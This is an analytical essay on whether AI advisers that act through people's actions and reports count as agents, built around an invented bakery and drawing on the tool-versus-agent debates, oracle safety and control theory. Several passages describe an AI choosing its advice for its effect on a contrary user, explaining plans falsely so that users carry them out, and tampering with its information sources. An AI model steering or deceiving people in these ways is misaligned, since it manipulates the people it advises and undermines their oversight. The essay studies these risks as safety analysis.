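# AI planning loops that run through human action and human reports

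## The loop of plan, human action and report

Many people now use AI systems as advisers on work that takes weeks. A person describes a goal, the system proposes what to do, the person does some of it and reports the results, and the system proposes what to do next. In this planning loop, the AI acts only through people and learns the results only from their reports. The work can be technical. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed changes to laboratory protocols, scientists carried them out, and the model revised its proposals from their results.

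Writers on AI safety have long distinguished systems that answer questions from systems that act, and some consider a system that only answers much safer. The loop is hard to classify this way because each exchange is advice, yet over three months the advice, the actions and the corrections add up to a sustained effort towards a goal.

### Twelve weeks in a bakery

In an invented example, a baker's goal is to raise her sales, and on a Monday morning she asks an AI system how. The AI replies with a plan of five suggestions: open half an hour earlier, sell half loaves, move the rye bread to the window, start a loyalty card, and post a photograph of the ovens every day. The baker thinks loyalty cards are a nuisance and has no time for photographs, so she does the other three. On Sunday evening she types in one sales figure, 4,180 dollars, and two sentences saying that the half loaves sold out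 by ten each morning and that almost nobody came early. The next day the AI offers five new suggestions, including a bigger batch of half loaves and a return to the old hours. She continues this way for twelve weeks.

The AI is the planner, the baker is the executor, and what she types on Sunday is the report. A round is one pass through plan, action, report and revised plan. After twelve rounds, the planner has made sixty suggestions, and the baker has carried out thirty-six of them and sent back twelve figures and twenty-four sentences.

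If she had asked once and never returned, she would have had one-shot advice. The first five suggestions might have been just as good, but the AI could not have withdrawn its suggestion to open early, because she would never have reported that nobody came.

The opposite case is an agent that acts through software. Suppose the baker also has an online shop and gives a model access to it. The model issues an instruction to change a price, a program carries it out and returns the sales data, and the model issues the next instruction. Developers call the surrounding program a harness. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that developers can prompt the company's Claude models directly and write their own agent loop, or rent a ready-made harness for long tasks. The same model can therefore be used in either loop, with the baker carrying out its instructions and reporting the results in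 one and a program doing so in the other.

| | One-shot advice | The baker's loop | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the plan | A person | A person | A program, on the model's instruction |
| What comes back to the model | Nothing | One figure and two sentences | The output of each command |
| Time for one round | There is only one | A week | Often seconds or minutes |
| Where a person can refuse a step | Before acting | Before acting, every week | Wherever the developer has built in an approval |

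The goal can also change from week to week. A software agent usually receives its goal at the start and works on it until it finishes or someone stops it, but the baker restates her goal every Monday, and by week six she may care more about free Saturdays than about sales.

### Pace, bandwidth and filtering

Pace is the number of rounds the loop completes in a day or a week. The baker's loop completes one round a week, and the AI takes perhaps a minute of that. The rest is baking, selling and waiting for enough customers to make the sales figure reliable, so a faster model would not help her much. Reporting every evening would raise the pace sevenfold with the same model, though each day's figure would be noisier than a week's.

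People who run such loops have reasons to speed them up. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, listed the pressures on rival groups that each own a powerful advisory AI. One was the pressure to cut the time the system sits idle, waiting for the next human interaction. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, agreed that the pressure would exist but doubted that it mattered much, since he expected the first group to own such a system to gain a decisive lead. The slow pace of a loop thus depends partly on how quickly shops and customers act, and partly on its operators' willingness to wait, which competition could reduce.

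Bandwidth is how much information passes in each direction in one round. The baker's Sunday report carries little. If she rounds her sales to the nearest ten dollars and they always stay below ten thousand, the figure takes one of a thousand values, which is about ten bits. The report's two sentences add more information, which is probably more useful, since the planner could not have learned about the half loaves from the figure alone. The plan can carry much more than the report, because five suggestions in free text can describe almost anything a person could do in a bakery.

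*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) quantifies how much information an AI can send out when it must choose from a list of answers its designers have checked beforehand. Choosing from m answers conveys at most log₂ m bits, so an AI that may only answer yes or no sends at most one bit. The baker could similarly write down thirty-two changes she would be happy to make and let the planner pick one each Monday. The planner would then send at most five bits a week, or sixty over the twelve weeks, and the plan could contain only changes she had already approved. A short list of answers restricts what the planner can bring about, while a report with little detail restricts what it can learn, and a loop can easily have one limit without the other.

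Filtering is the executor's choice of what passes from the plan into action and from action into the report. The baker filters the plan when she drops the loyalty card, and she would also be filtering it if she opened fifteen minutes earlier instead of thirty. There are ten ways to pick three suggestions out of five, so unless she says which three she tried, the planner has one sales figure and ten possible explanations for it, not counting outside causes such as the weather. She filters again on Sunday, when she decides what to include in her two-sentence report. If a street fair brought in half of Saturday's customers and she leaves it out, the planner will attribute the good week to the half loaves.

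Filtering and limited bandwidth are easy to confuse because both make the report poorer, but the difference shows when one of them changes. A camera over the counter and a feed from the till would greatly increase the incoming bandwidth and replace most of the baker's reporting, but she would still be just as free to ignore the loyalty card.

### Where the memory is

Memory is whatever carries information from one week to the next. Without it, the twelve rounds would be twelve separate conversations. It can be stored in several places at once.

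In the simplest set-up, the model retains nothing between messages, so the conversation can serve as the loop's record only if the calling program stores it and sends it back. Anthropic describes its interface as stateless by default, meaning that the caller sends the full conversation with every request. In week nine, for example, the model receives weeks one to eight as text. The caller may also write the earlier replies, which need not have come from Claude. Whoever keeps the transcript can therefore shorten it, correct it, or insert advice that the planner never gave, and a different model could take over in week six and work from the same record. Anthropic is testing threads that its own service stores, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request, so a weekly loop still needs someone to keep the record elsewhere.

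Consumer products also keep notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024, mostly facts that a user had told it to keep. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which builds a picture of the user from past chats without being asked to remember anything. A stronger version followed in 2026. Users can read a summary of this picture and correct it. In one OpenAI example, a user asks about flash equipment for underwater photography. ChatGPT gave a general shopping checklist without memory, but with memory it named a flash trigger that fitted the user's camera housing. OpenAI chose these examples itself, so they illustrate the feature's purpose but don't establish how often it works.

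Notes of this kind are incomplete. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* warns users that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats. The notes also go out of date. In one of OpenAI's examples, the system recommends takeaway food in Singapore to someone who has already flown home. A note that the bakery opens at half past five would mislead the planner in the same way once the baker had gone back to six. Memory therefore also limits the information available to the planner, which in week ten may have less information about week three than the baker assumes.

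Reports can also affect the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* tells users that the company may use their chats and saved memories to improve its models if they leave a setting on. This would require a new round of training, and one bakery's twelve short reports would be a tiny part of the data. The effect could be larger if thousands of bakers used the planner, because the model might then learn from all their reports together.

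The last place that holds memory is the baker and her shop, and no settings page can turn this memory off. She remembers that the early opening failed, and the rye bread is still in the window.

If every conversation starts blank, how much of the loop remains depends on what the baker types. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes a mode called Temporary Chat that doesn't use stored memory, and she could open one each Monday. If she asks only the bare question each time, the planner receives no information about her results and may well suggest opening early again in weeks two and seven. It is then giving one-shot advice twelve times. Only she learns from the results, much as she would if she consulted a handbook on small shops once a week and skipped the pages that had already failed her.

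If the baker types only last week's figure and her present hours and product range, the planner can work from the shop's current state but cannot trace which of its earlier ideas led there. If she begins with twenty lines on what she has tried and what resulted, she restores the loop by supplying its history herself. The loop therefore continues even when conversations start blank, but the baker now has to keep the memory. This adds another filter, because she chooses which parts of the past the planner works from.

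### A definition that covers one pass

A well-known attempt to separate advisers from actors came a year after the exchange with Tallinn. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a research group that worked on the safety of future AI. Its members, he argued, took it for granted that a powerful AI would be an agent, and neglected the possibility of a tool. In his definition both begin with the same instruction: "Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, based on existing data set D." The agent then executes A. The tool displays A to the user, along with the intermediate results it would probably cause and other actions that would also score well. In symbols, both compute

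A* = argmax_A E[P | A, D],

the action with the highest expected value of P given the data, and they differ only in what happens to A* afterwards.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. He thought that programmers can separate calculating from executing in nearly all existing software, and that they could probably do so in a very capable AI too. He had sketched such a program in the 2011 emails. It turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of stored data, reports the action that scores best, and then ends.

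By this definition the baker's AI is a tool on each of the twelve Mondays, because it calculates and displays. But the definition describes a single pass and doesn't cover reports coming back. In the bakery the data set grows each week. D₂ is D₁ plus the first Sunday's report, D₃ adds the second, and by week nine a good part of D records the effects of the planner's earlier suggestions on the shop. Karnofsky's instruction begins with an "existing" data set and doesn't specify how that data set came to exist. The driver who asks for another route is not a counterexample, because she revises the plan before she drives, and nothing in the example returns to the program after the journey.

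He came closest to the subject when he answered the worry that a tool might need to gather information. He wrote that a tool could openly show what further data it needed and why, and that people could let it skip some steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. Such data would help improve an answer, whereas the baker's report describes the consequences of an answer already given.

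Tallinn came close to identifying this gap in 2011, when he suggested that it would be "rather trivial" to wrap Karnofsky's program in a main loop that would call the predictor repeatedly to maximise some goal. Karnofsky replied that this was probably, though not definitely, right. Nobody has written a main loop for the bakery, but the baker does much of what that code would do by asking, acting and coming back. Writers have disputed how to interpret such cases since Armstrong (2012) replied in *Tools versus agents* that a tool's calculation would favour plans that bring people back to it for more feedback.

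The related term "oracle" causes some confusion here. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Nick Bostrom distinguished it from the genie, which fulfils wishes, and the sovereign, which has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Karnofsky called his own design a form of oracle in 2011, but in 2012 he distinguished the two. The oracles he had read about were AIs with goals of their own, either confined to a box or designed with the goal of answering helpfully, whereas his tool had no motives. The paper's definition covers both, because it concerns only what the system can do. The baker's planner is an oracle in this sense as long as it produces only text, but a chat assistant that can also place orders with the flour supplier is not.

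Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that an AI that acts as an oracle in each exchange might still give a series of answers that are each safe but together do harm. They therefore required, in addition to a short list of answers, that the AI's reward depend only on its next answer. A developer who rewarded the baker's planner for her sales over the whole twelve weeks would drop this condition, even though the planner would still only give answers.

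The loop raises two questions. The first is whether it amounts to an agent that acts and observes through the baker, with each step taking a week. The second is whether its pace, its bandwidth and the baker's filtering change the danger or only postpone it.

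## Whether the loop counts as an agent

Whether the baker's loop is an agent depends partly on which of several research definitions is used. The main ones set no minimum speed, so a system can qualify whether each step takes a second or a week. They differ on what an agent does need.

### If advertising stopped working

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule linking what a system observes to what it does. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not, because it would stay as it was if the pipe were wider.

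In their simplest worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to step left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on the ice and goes the other way. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it steps right, and 0.3 if it steps left. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese has a 90% chance of being on the left, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn this steps left instead. This change in the mouse's decision rule is the evidence of agency. A single slip on the ice doesn't test for agency, because it happens after the mouse has chosen.

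Suppose that in week three the planner suggested a weekly advertisement in the local paper, the baker paid for it, and new customers came. In week eight, most of the town stops reading the paper. Unlike a single misprinted advertisement, which would be a one-time accident, this is a lasting change in the effect of advertising, and something in the bakery ought to respond to it.

A model answering a single request will not adapt if its suggestions start to have different effects. If the baker asks only her question, the model may well go on suggesting advertisements even if they no longer work. Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it would go on switching as before if someone altered its heater to cool the room. They take the same view of most policies learned from rewards, once training is over and the policy is fixed.

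They do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. They also count a learned policy together with its training process. A language model and its developer might count for the same reason. If advertising stopped working everywhere, later training data would reflect that, and later models would give different advice. But this larger system takes months to adapt, and it adapts to whatever the developer trains for, which need not be one bakery's sales.

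The model with its record does better than the model alone. By week nine the transcript contains two Sundays of falling sales and a remark that nobody mentions the advertisement any more, and the model proposes dropping it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which builds on this definition, counts such a change as a weak form of adaptation, even though the model's weights stay the same. The paper calls it contextual because the model adjusts only to the conversation, whereas a person can reconsider the whole strategy.

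Miehling and colleagues also require some model of how actions lead to outcomes. They rank language models low here because, they argue, such models work with correlations rather than the effects of interventions. That ranking covers the model alone, but in the bakery each Sunday's report records what happened after somebody made a change, which is the kind of evidence they think the model lacks. The model receives this evidence only if the baker types it. If she leaves out both the advertisement and the fall in sales, the model with its record fails the requirement because of her omission.

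The baker passes the test on her own because she can see the short queue, ask a regular customer about the paper, and cancel the advertisement on Thursday. The whole loop therefore passes trivially, because it contains her.

Finding out which part of the loop adapts requires holding the other part fixed. If the baker pays for whatever the planner suggests and types in only the sales figure, and the shop still drops the advertisement, then the planner caused the change. If the shop drops it even when the planner keeps repeating its week-three plan, the baker did. The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* works similarly. It fixes every variable but one, changes one of the fixed variables, and checks whether the free one responds.

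### How a question-answering system becomes an agent

Another approach is to list the properties an agent must have. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) name three, each a matter of degree: affordances, the actions open to a system; goal-directedness, a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal; and intelligence, the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. They argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the ways that concern them, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

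The planner only produces text, but it has affordances through the baker, who reads the text and moves the rye bread. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI on an isolated computer has some affordances through its human operators. The planner's affordances are limited to what the baker is willing to do. In an ordinary week, the baker follows three out of five suggestions.

The goal can also come from outside the model. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict human text has no preferences about the world, though later training to follow instructions usually gives it some. Even without that later training, a model can serve a goal if someone includes it in the text the model receives at every step, as the baker does each Monday when she types that she wants higher sales. Bengio and colleagues add that pursuing a goal requires a lasting state that keeps track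 of it. In the bakery, the transcript or the baker's memory provides that state.

Some researchers have proposed a "Scientist AI" as an alternative to agents. It would form theories to explain its data and estimate the probability of an answer to a question. It would retain nothing between questions, so two identical questions would get the same result. But the researchers warn several times that users could turn it into an agent, on purpose or by accident. A user could keep asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, use surrounding software to carry out the answers, and feed in the new observations. Feeding its earlier outputs back in would let it update its knowledge from one question to the next, which the researchers specifically want to avoid.

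The baker does all of this by hand, as she does the work of Tallinn's main loop. The warning does not depend on software carrying out the steps.

Bengio and colleagues' own plan for scientific research contains nearly the same loop, which they regard as non-agentic. The Scientist AI weighs several theories and proposes experiments to help distinguish them. People perform the experiments, the results join the data, and the cycle repeats. Both loops involve people, delays and returning data, so the difference must lie in how the system selects its proposals. An experiment scores well if its result would reduce uncertainty, whatever that result is, but a sales plan scores well only if sales go up. The baker could use the research version by asking from which change she would learn the most about why customers stay away before seven.

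I don't think the distinction fully holds, and neither do they, because a system that selects for information might find ways to tamper with the sources of that information. They propose excluding such tampering from the experiments the system may consider.

### What the human in the middle adds

Karnofsky thought his tool was much safer than an agent because it left the acting to a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered on behalf of the institute Karnofsky had criticised. He called the tool a planning oracle rather than an agent, but argued that the hard parts would be much the same in both: predicting the world, searching for plans, and working out what the user wants.

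Karnofsky's program scores every possible action, but Yudkowsky replied that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Some faster methods guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. Open-ended problems are far harder. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions of the Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20. A real system's plan would therefore reflect both the user's goal and the kinds of plan the system can easily generate. If the baker asks how to increase sales and gets five suggestions out of an enormous number, her goal alone doesn't explain why she got those five.

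Showing the plan to the user also causes problems, because the user may not be able to understand or check it. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but it bases the recommendation on a search through billions of sequences. An oracle might offer a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer when no human could check the claim. Designers could respond by making the system prefer plans that users understand, but then the system would also optimise the explanation.

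Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The oracle tells him, accurately, that he will soon die, and he ends his life in despair. This outcome meets his request because he no longer has the disease and spent nothing to get rid of it. If the system instead scored plans by how good their outcomes were, it might explain a plan falsely so that the user would carry it out.

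This matters little for half loaves, because the baker can see whether they sell. It would matter more for a new flour whose benefit should appear after three months, because she would have to trust the explanation until then.

The two also disagreed about whether people would stay in the loop at all. Karnofsky expected AI to develop as a tool that makes suggestions, because most software works that way. Yudkowsky countered with examples of computers that reallocate memory without asking, cars that adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs that place orders within microseconds. He argued that programmers bring in human help mainly where machines cannot yet do something that humans can. That describes the bakery fairly well, since the planner cannot move the rye bread. Yudkowsky also said that he had thought a good deal about what exactly people gain when a human approves an AI's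 suggestion, but had made little progress in stating it precisely.

### Advice selected for its effects

A more precise statement came from an online discussion of the Scientist AI proposal. According to an opponent's reading of the comment, one commenter held that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system unless nobody acts on its answers.

The opponent replied that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent those outcomes. Such outputs must vary with how people will respond, but a truthful oracle's answers do not, because the standard they must meet is truth. If people respond differently to the same answer, the outcomes differ.

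A contrary baker makes the difference visible. Suppose that opening at six brings in 4,200 dollars a week and opening at half past five brings in 4,000, and that this baker always does the opposite of what an AI tells her about opening hours. When she asks which time earns more, a truthful planner answers six, so she opens at half past five and takes 4,000. A planner that selects its words for their effect on sales answers half past five, so she opens at six and takes 4,200. If r(a) is what she does on receiving advice a, this second planner computes

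a* = argmax_a E[sales | r(a)],

and its advice changes whenever r does. The truthful planner's calculation contains no r.

Kenton and colleagues have a test that distinguishes the two planners. Once they find that a system's output responds to some change in the world, they cut the output off from everything it influences and check whether it still responds. If it doesn't, the system was responding for the sake of the consequences. In the bakery, the baker could do this by announcing that she will ignore all advice for a month. A planner that selects purely for that month's sales then has no reason to revise its advice about the failed advertisement, but a truthful one still revises it.

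Self-fulfilling predictions, which the opponent's argument left out, are a difficulty for truthful planners. If the planner predicts that the shop will sell twelve rye loaves on Tuesday, the baker bakes twelve and probably sells them all. A prediction of twenty might have come true in the same way. Truthfulness therefore doesn't determine which number to predict, and the planner needs another basis for choosing. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions on the assumption that the answer will have no influence on the world.

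Another comment raised a harder case. People often use an oracle's answers in very obvious ways, such as by asking what code to put into a robot and then putting it there. The baker's usual question is of this sort. A true answer to "Which five changes would raise my sales most?" has to name effective changes, so her question leads even a truthful planner to return a plan that optimises sales. This planner still won't adjust its words to get round her refusals, unless she asks which message to her would raise sales most.

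The commenters' views ended up fairly close. The opponent of the no-free-lunch claim accepted that a feedback loop with the world, or a request for plans, could extract more agency from an oracle, and considered the feedback loop more dangerous. The baker's loop includes both a request for plans and feedback from the world.

Nobody can tell from the chat window which sort of planner is behind it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that scores its choices by how many clicks a model of the user predicts. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, had earlier proposed this design with other colleagues so that the system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if developers build the user model from past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions and therefore the system's choices. The system then adapts to its own influence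 on people even though it uses only predicted clicks. A planner trained on users' approval of earlier advice could come to depend on people's reactions in the same way. It might or might not also anticipate how this week's advice will affect later reports.

### Where the agent ends

All these tests require someone to specify first what the system is. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency requires such a choice. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on the observer's prior commitments, which together make up a reference frame.

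The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated how an agent's boundary can shift with the example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In this sense, the planner could be the baker's stick, or she could be the planner's.

The source of an action is no easier to settle. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. A baker who moves the rye bread on advice is somewhere between the two. Abel and colleagues rely here on *Discovering Agents*, which acknowledges that its results depend on which variables the model includes. A model that includes only the plan and the sales leaves out the baker's decision.

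Goals are too easy to attribute, because even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so. Adaptation is ambiguous in the same way as the earlier case of the model with its transcript, because a fixed rule counts as adaptive if one looks at its changing outputs but not if one looks at the rule itself.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how an observer could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain number of minutes. The planner's suggestions might likewise fit the goal of higher sales, of higher sales without Saturday work, or of advice that the baker will like. Goals are even harder to distinguish when two agents influence each other, because each one's best choice can depend on the other's rule, and the calculations grow exponentially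 with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attempts to measure it show only how well a formal model fits a system.

If they are right, nobody can determine the loop's one true goal from its behaviour. An observer can still compare cases without a complete statement of the goal, and see whether the advice changes when advertising fails or when the baker turns contrary. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention is the frame with the most predictive power. Someone who wants to predict what the bakery will be like in a year would then draw the boundary around the parts whose replacement would change the prediction.

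### Planner, baker or pair

On one view, the planner and its record are the agent, and the baker is its equipment. She supplies the movements and readings that a program supplies in the online shop. The planner revises its plan when advertising fails, it has affordances through her, and the transcript preserves the aim. The aim can come from her because Miehling and colleagues require only freedom in choosing means, not ends. This view is most convincing if a stranger could replace the baker in week six, follow the same messages, and keep the shop on much the same course.

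On the opposing view, the baker is the agent and the planner is her tool. She chose the goal and can change it, for example if she wants Saturdays free. She rejects two in five of the planner's suggestions, and if she doesn't consult it on a Monday, it does nothing. She would have noticed the failed advertisement herself. A handbook also affects what its reader does, and nobody calls it an agent. The strongest evidence for this view would be that another model, or a handbook, could replace the planner in week six with little change to the shop.

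There is a case for counting the pair as an agent when both replacements would change the shop. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in which one program, the critic, estimates the reward that each action would bring, and another, the actor, follows the critic's advice. Because the critic aims only at accurate estimates, an analyst who doesn't model the actor as an agent can conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings, which they say is incorrect. A coarser diagram that treats the two programs as a single agent shows that the system has an incentive to influence both its surroundings and the reward.

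If a planner forecasts sales honestly and a baker always picks the plan with the highest forecast, the pair will push sales up week after week, even if every forecast is true. The truthful-oracle argument therefore shows that the planner doesn't choose its words for their effects, but it doesn't show that the loop as a whole lacks agency.

However, two agents can share a goal and still be separate agents. In another example from *Discovering Agents*, a human and a robot pursue the same goal, and the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The paper treats this as an error that occurs because the case breaks one of the algorithm's assumptions. A baker who has her own reasons for wanting sales and is free to stop asking is more like the human in that example than like the actor program.

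In principle, an experiment could decide between the three views. Two bakers and two models would run the same shop in all four combinations, and the advertising would fail in week eight each time. If the shop's recovery varied with the model and hardly at all with the baker, the planner would be steering. If it varied only with the baker, she would be steering. If it depended on the combination, so that a model succeeded with one baker and failed with the other, the pair would be better described as steering together. The failure in week eight is essential because something can affect the shop without steering it. If a baker made decisions by tossing a coin every Monday, the coin would affect the shop but would not respond when the advertising failed.

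| Fact about the loop | Favours the planner as agent | Favours the baker as agent | Favours the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she does with the suggestions | Carries out nearly all of them unchanged | Uses a few that suit plans she already has | Reworks them, and the planner builds on her changes |
| How the failed advertisement comes to light | The planner infers it from sales figures | She notices it and cancels | She reports a clue and the planner interprets it |
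| A new baker takes over in week six | The shop stays on course | The shop changes course | The shop changes course |
| A new model takes over in week six | The shop changes course | The shop stays on course | The shop changes course |
| She starts doing the opposite of the advice | The advice changes to secure the same result | The advice stays the same and she gets a different result | The advice stays the same until her next report |

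In the bakery example, the baker and planner together are the best candidate for the agent. The baker chose which thirty-six of the sixty suggestions to carry out, but the bigger batch of half loaves came from her report and the planner's response to it. If she carried out all five suggestions every week and replaced her two-sentence report with a feed from the till, the planner and its record would become the stronger candidate, even though each round still took a week. She could reach that point by gradually relying more on the planner, without ever deciding to, so even if the pair is the best candidate in week two, that may have changed by week twelve.

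## What replanning achieves in decision theory

The baker's planner writes a new plan every Monday from what she typed on Sunday. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal, has proofs of how much this kind of planner can gain from reports it did not count on receiving. A planner that counts on future reports can gain more, but it may also have an incentive to influence them.

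### Three ways to plan for three Fridays

Suppose three Fridays remain before Christmas, and the baker bakes one batch of a special loaf each Friday. Her seeded loaf sells out 60% of the time. An olive loaf, which she has never sold, would sell out 90% of the time if the town likes olives and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Every Sunday she reports whether the batch sold out, and she wants as many sell-outs as possible.

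An open-loop plan is a list of three loaves that the baker follows whatever happens. With replanning, the planner works out the best list for the remaining Fridays as if no more reports would come. She bakes the first loaf on it, and after Sunday's report the planner replaces the rest with a new list. Control theorists call this open-loop feedback control. A closed-loop policy is a rule chosen with later reports taken into account, such as "bake olive first, and keep baking it only if it sells out".

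Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, complained that engineers used "feedback" and "closed-loop" interchangeably. He used "feedback" for controllers that respond to past reports without allowing for future ones, a category that includes replanning, and "closed-loop" for controllers that respond to past reports and also allow for future ones.

Closed-loop policies are much harder to find. For three Fridays and two loaves there are 8 lists but 128 rules, because a rule has to specify a loaf for every possible sequence of reports. For twelve Fridays there are 4,096 lists, and the number of rules has more than 1,200 digits. Good methods don't check every rule, but Tse wrote that the best one still can't be computed numerically in most problems.

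### Why replanning does no worse on average

Say there is a 70% chance that the town likes olives. The olive loaf then sells out with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which is higher than the seeded loaf's 0.6. The best fixed list is the olive loaf three times, with 1.98 expected sell-outs.

A replanner also starts with olive. If the batch sells out, the probability that the town likes olives rises to about 0.95 and the chance of another sell-out to 0.86, so it keeps the olive loaf for both remaining weeks. If the batch doesn't sell out, the chance that the next one will falls to 0.26, and the planner switches to the seeded loaf. The expected total is

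0.66 + 0.66 × (2 × 0.864) + 0.34 × (2 × 0.6) ≈ 2.21.

No closed-loop policy does better here, although the replanner never allowed for a single future report.

Replanning can never do worse than the best fixed list in expectation. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009), a chapter of lecture notes, states this result and refers to a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas for the proof. The reasoning runs backwards from the last week. Let P_k be the expected number of sell-outs from week k onwards under the best fixed list, given the reports so far, and let J_k be the expected number if the planner goes on replanning. In the last week the two are equal, because there is nothing left to revise. In any earlier week, with g_k for that week's result,

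J_k = E[g_k + J_{k+1}] ≥ E[g_k + P_{k+1}] ≥ P_k.

The first inequality holds because replanning is already known to be at least as good from the following week on. The second holds because the planner can always keep the rest of its old list, and it switches only if the new report makes another list look better.

The guarantee holds only on average. There is a 7% chance that the town likes olives and the first batch still fails to sell out, in which case the replanner drops a good loaf. The guarantee requires correct probabilities, so it does not cover a planner that badly misjudges the town. It also requires the planner to use those probabilities in full. Certainty-equivalent control, a common shortcut, replans every round but treats its best estimate as certain. According to the lecture notes, this can do strictly worse than a fixed plan.

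*A comparison of control strategies applied to a pricing problem in retail* (2017) tested the certainty-equivalence shortcut against replanning that keeps track of uncertainty. Both methods set a price at each decision time. Replanning that tracked uncertainty came an order of magnitude closer to the profits of the best possible policy than certainty equivalence did, but it required much more computation.

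The lecturer who stated Bertsekas's result did not find it very exciting, because a fixed plan is often very bad and beating it proves little. *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) reports a stronger result for systems with little noise. Repeated planning from the current state comes within order ε⁴ of the optimum, where ε measures the size of the disturbances. Halving the disturbances would cut that error to about a sixteenth. But the planner has to start from the current state, and the bakery's planner gets its information about that state only from what the baker types.

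### What pace changes

The calculation doesn't use the length of a week, so three rounds with these probabilities yield 2.21 expected successes at any speed. Bertsekas (2024), in *POMDP, Systems with Changing Parameters, Adaptive Control, Model Predictive Control*, gives students an informal recipe for setting up such problems: define the possible actions, then the stages and the information available at each, and then a state that summarises everything in the past that matters for later decisions. The stages are numbered, and they could last a second or a month.

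Pace therefore matters only through what happens between steps. For example, the town's taste may change. After one sell-out, the chance of another is 0.86 if taste stays the same, but 0.72 if there is a one-in-five chance that the town has switched between liking and disliking olives by the following Friday. A slower loop leaves more time for taste to change, so each report is less useful by the time the planner uses it. The baker also has more time to think, ask her customers or refuse, which changes the next action and report. If there is a deadline, such as Christmas, a slower loop also allows fewer rounds.

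### Trying something in order to learn

If the chance that the town likes olives is only 50%, the olive loaf's chance of selling out is 0.5, and the best fixed list is the seeded loaf three times, for 1.80 expected sell-outs. The replanner also starts with the seeded loaf. Sunday's report gives no information about olives, so the replanner makes the same choice on Monday and never tries the olive loaf. Its expected total is also 1.80.

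A planner that counts on later reports tries the olive loaf first. This costs it 0.1 expected sell-outs in the first week. Half the time the batch sells out, and the chance of another sell-out rises to 0.82. The planner stays with olive in week two and, if that batch fails, returns to seeded in week three. If the first batch fails, it bakes seeded twice. The total is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.82 + 0.838) + 0.5 × 1.2 ≈ 1.93,

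where 0.838 is the chance of a sell-out in week three after a good first week.

| Chance that the town likes olives | Best fixed list | Replanning | Best closed-loop policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.98 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| 50% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.93 |

With three weeks to go, the two planners choose differently whenever that chance lies between about 41% and 62.5%. Above that range the olive loaf is the better bet anyway, and below it the trial's expected loss is larger than the expected gain from the information. The trial also helps less when fewer weeks remain to use its result. With two weeks left and even odds, it would add just 0.01.

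Tse credits the control theorist Feldbaum with pointing out that an action can both get a good result now and produce information for later. Control theorists use the term "dual control" for methods that balance these two purposes. In Tse's terms, a replanner learns by accident, as it did when the olive loaf happened to be the better choice, while a closed-loop controller can learn deliberately. Tse also warned against too much probing, since each probe sacrifices some immediate performance. In one standard class of problems, with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, probing has no value because the actions don't affect how accurate later estimates will be.

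Some methods make the balance adjustable. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) adds to the replanner's objective a penalty for having too little information. The method is ordinary replanning when the penalty's weight is zero, and it probes more as the weight increases. A developer could set such a weight without computing the best closed-loop policy.

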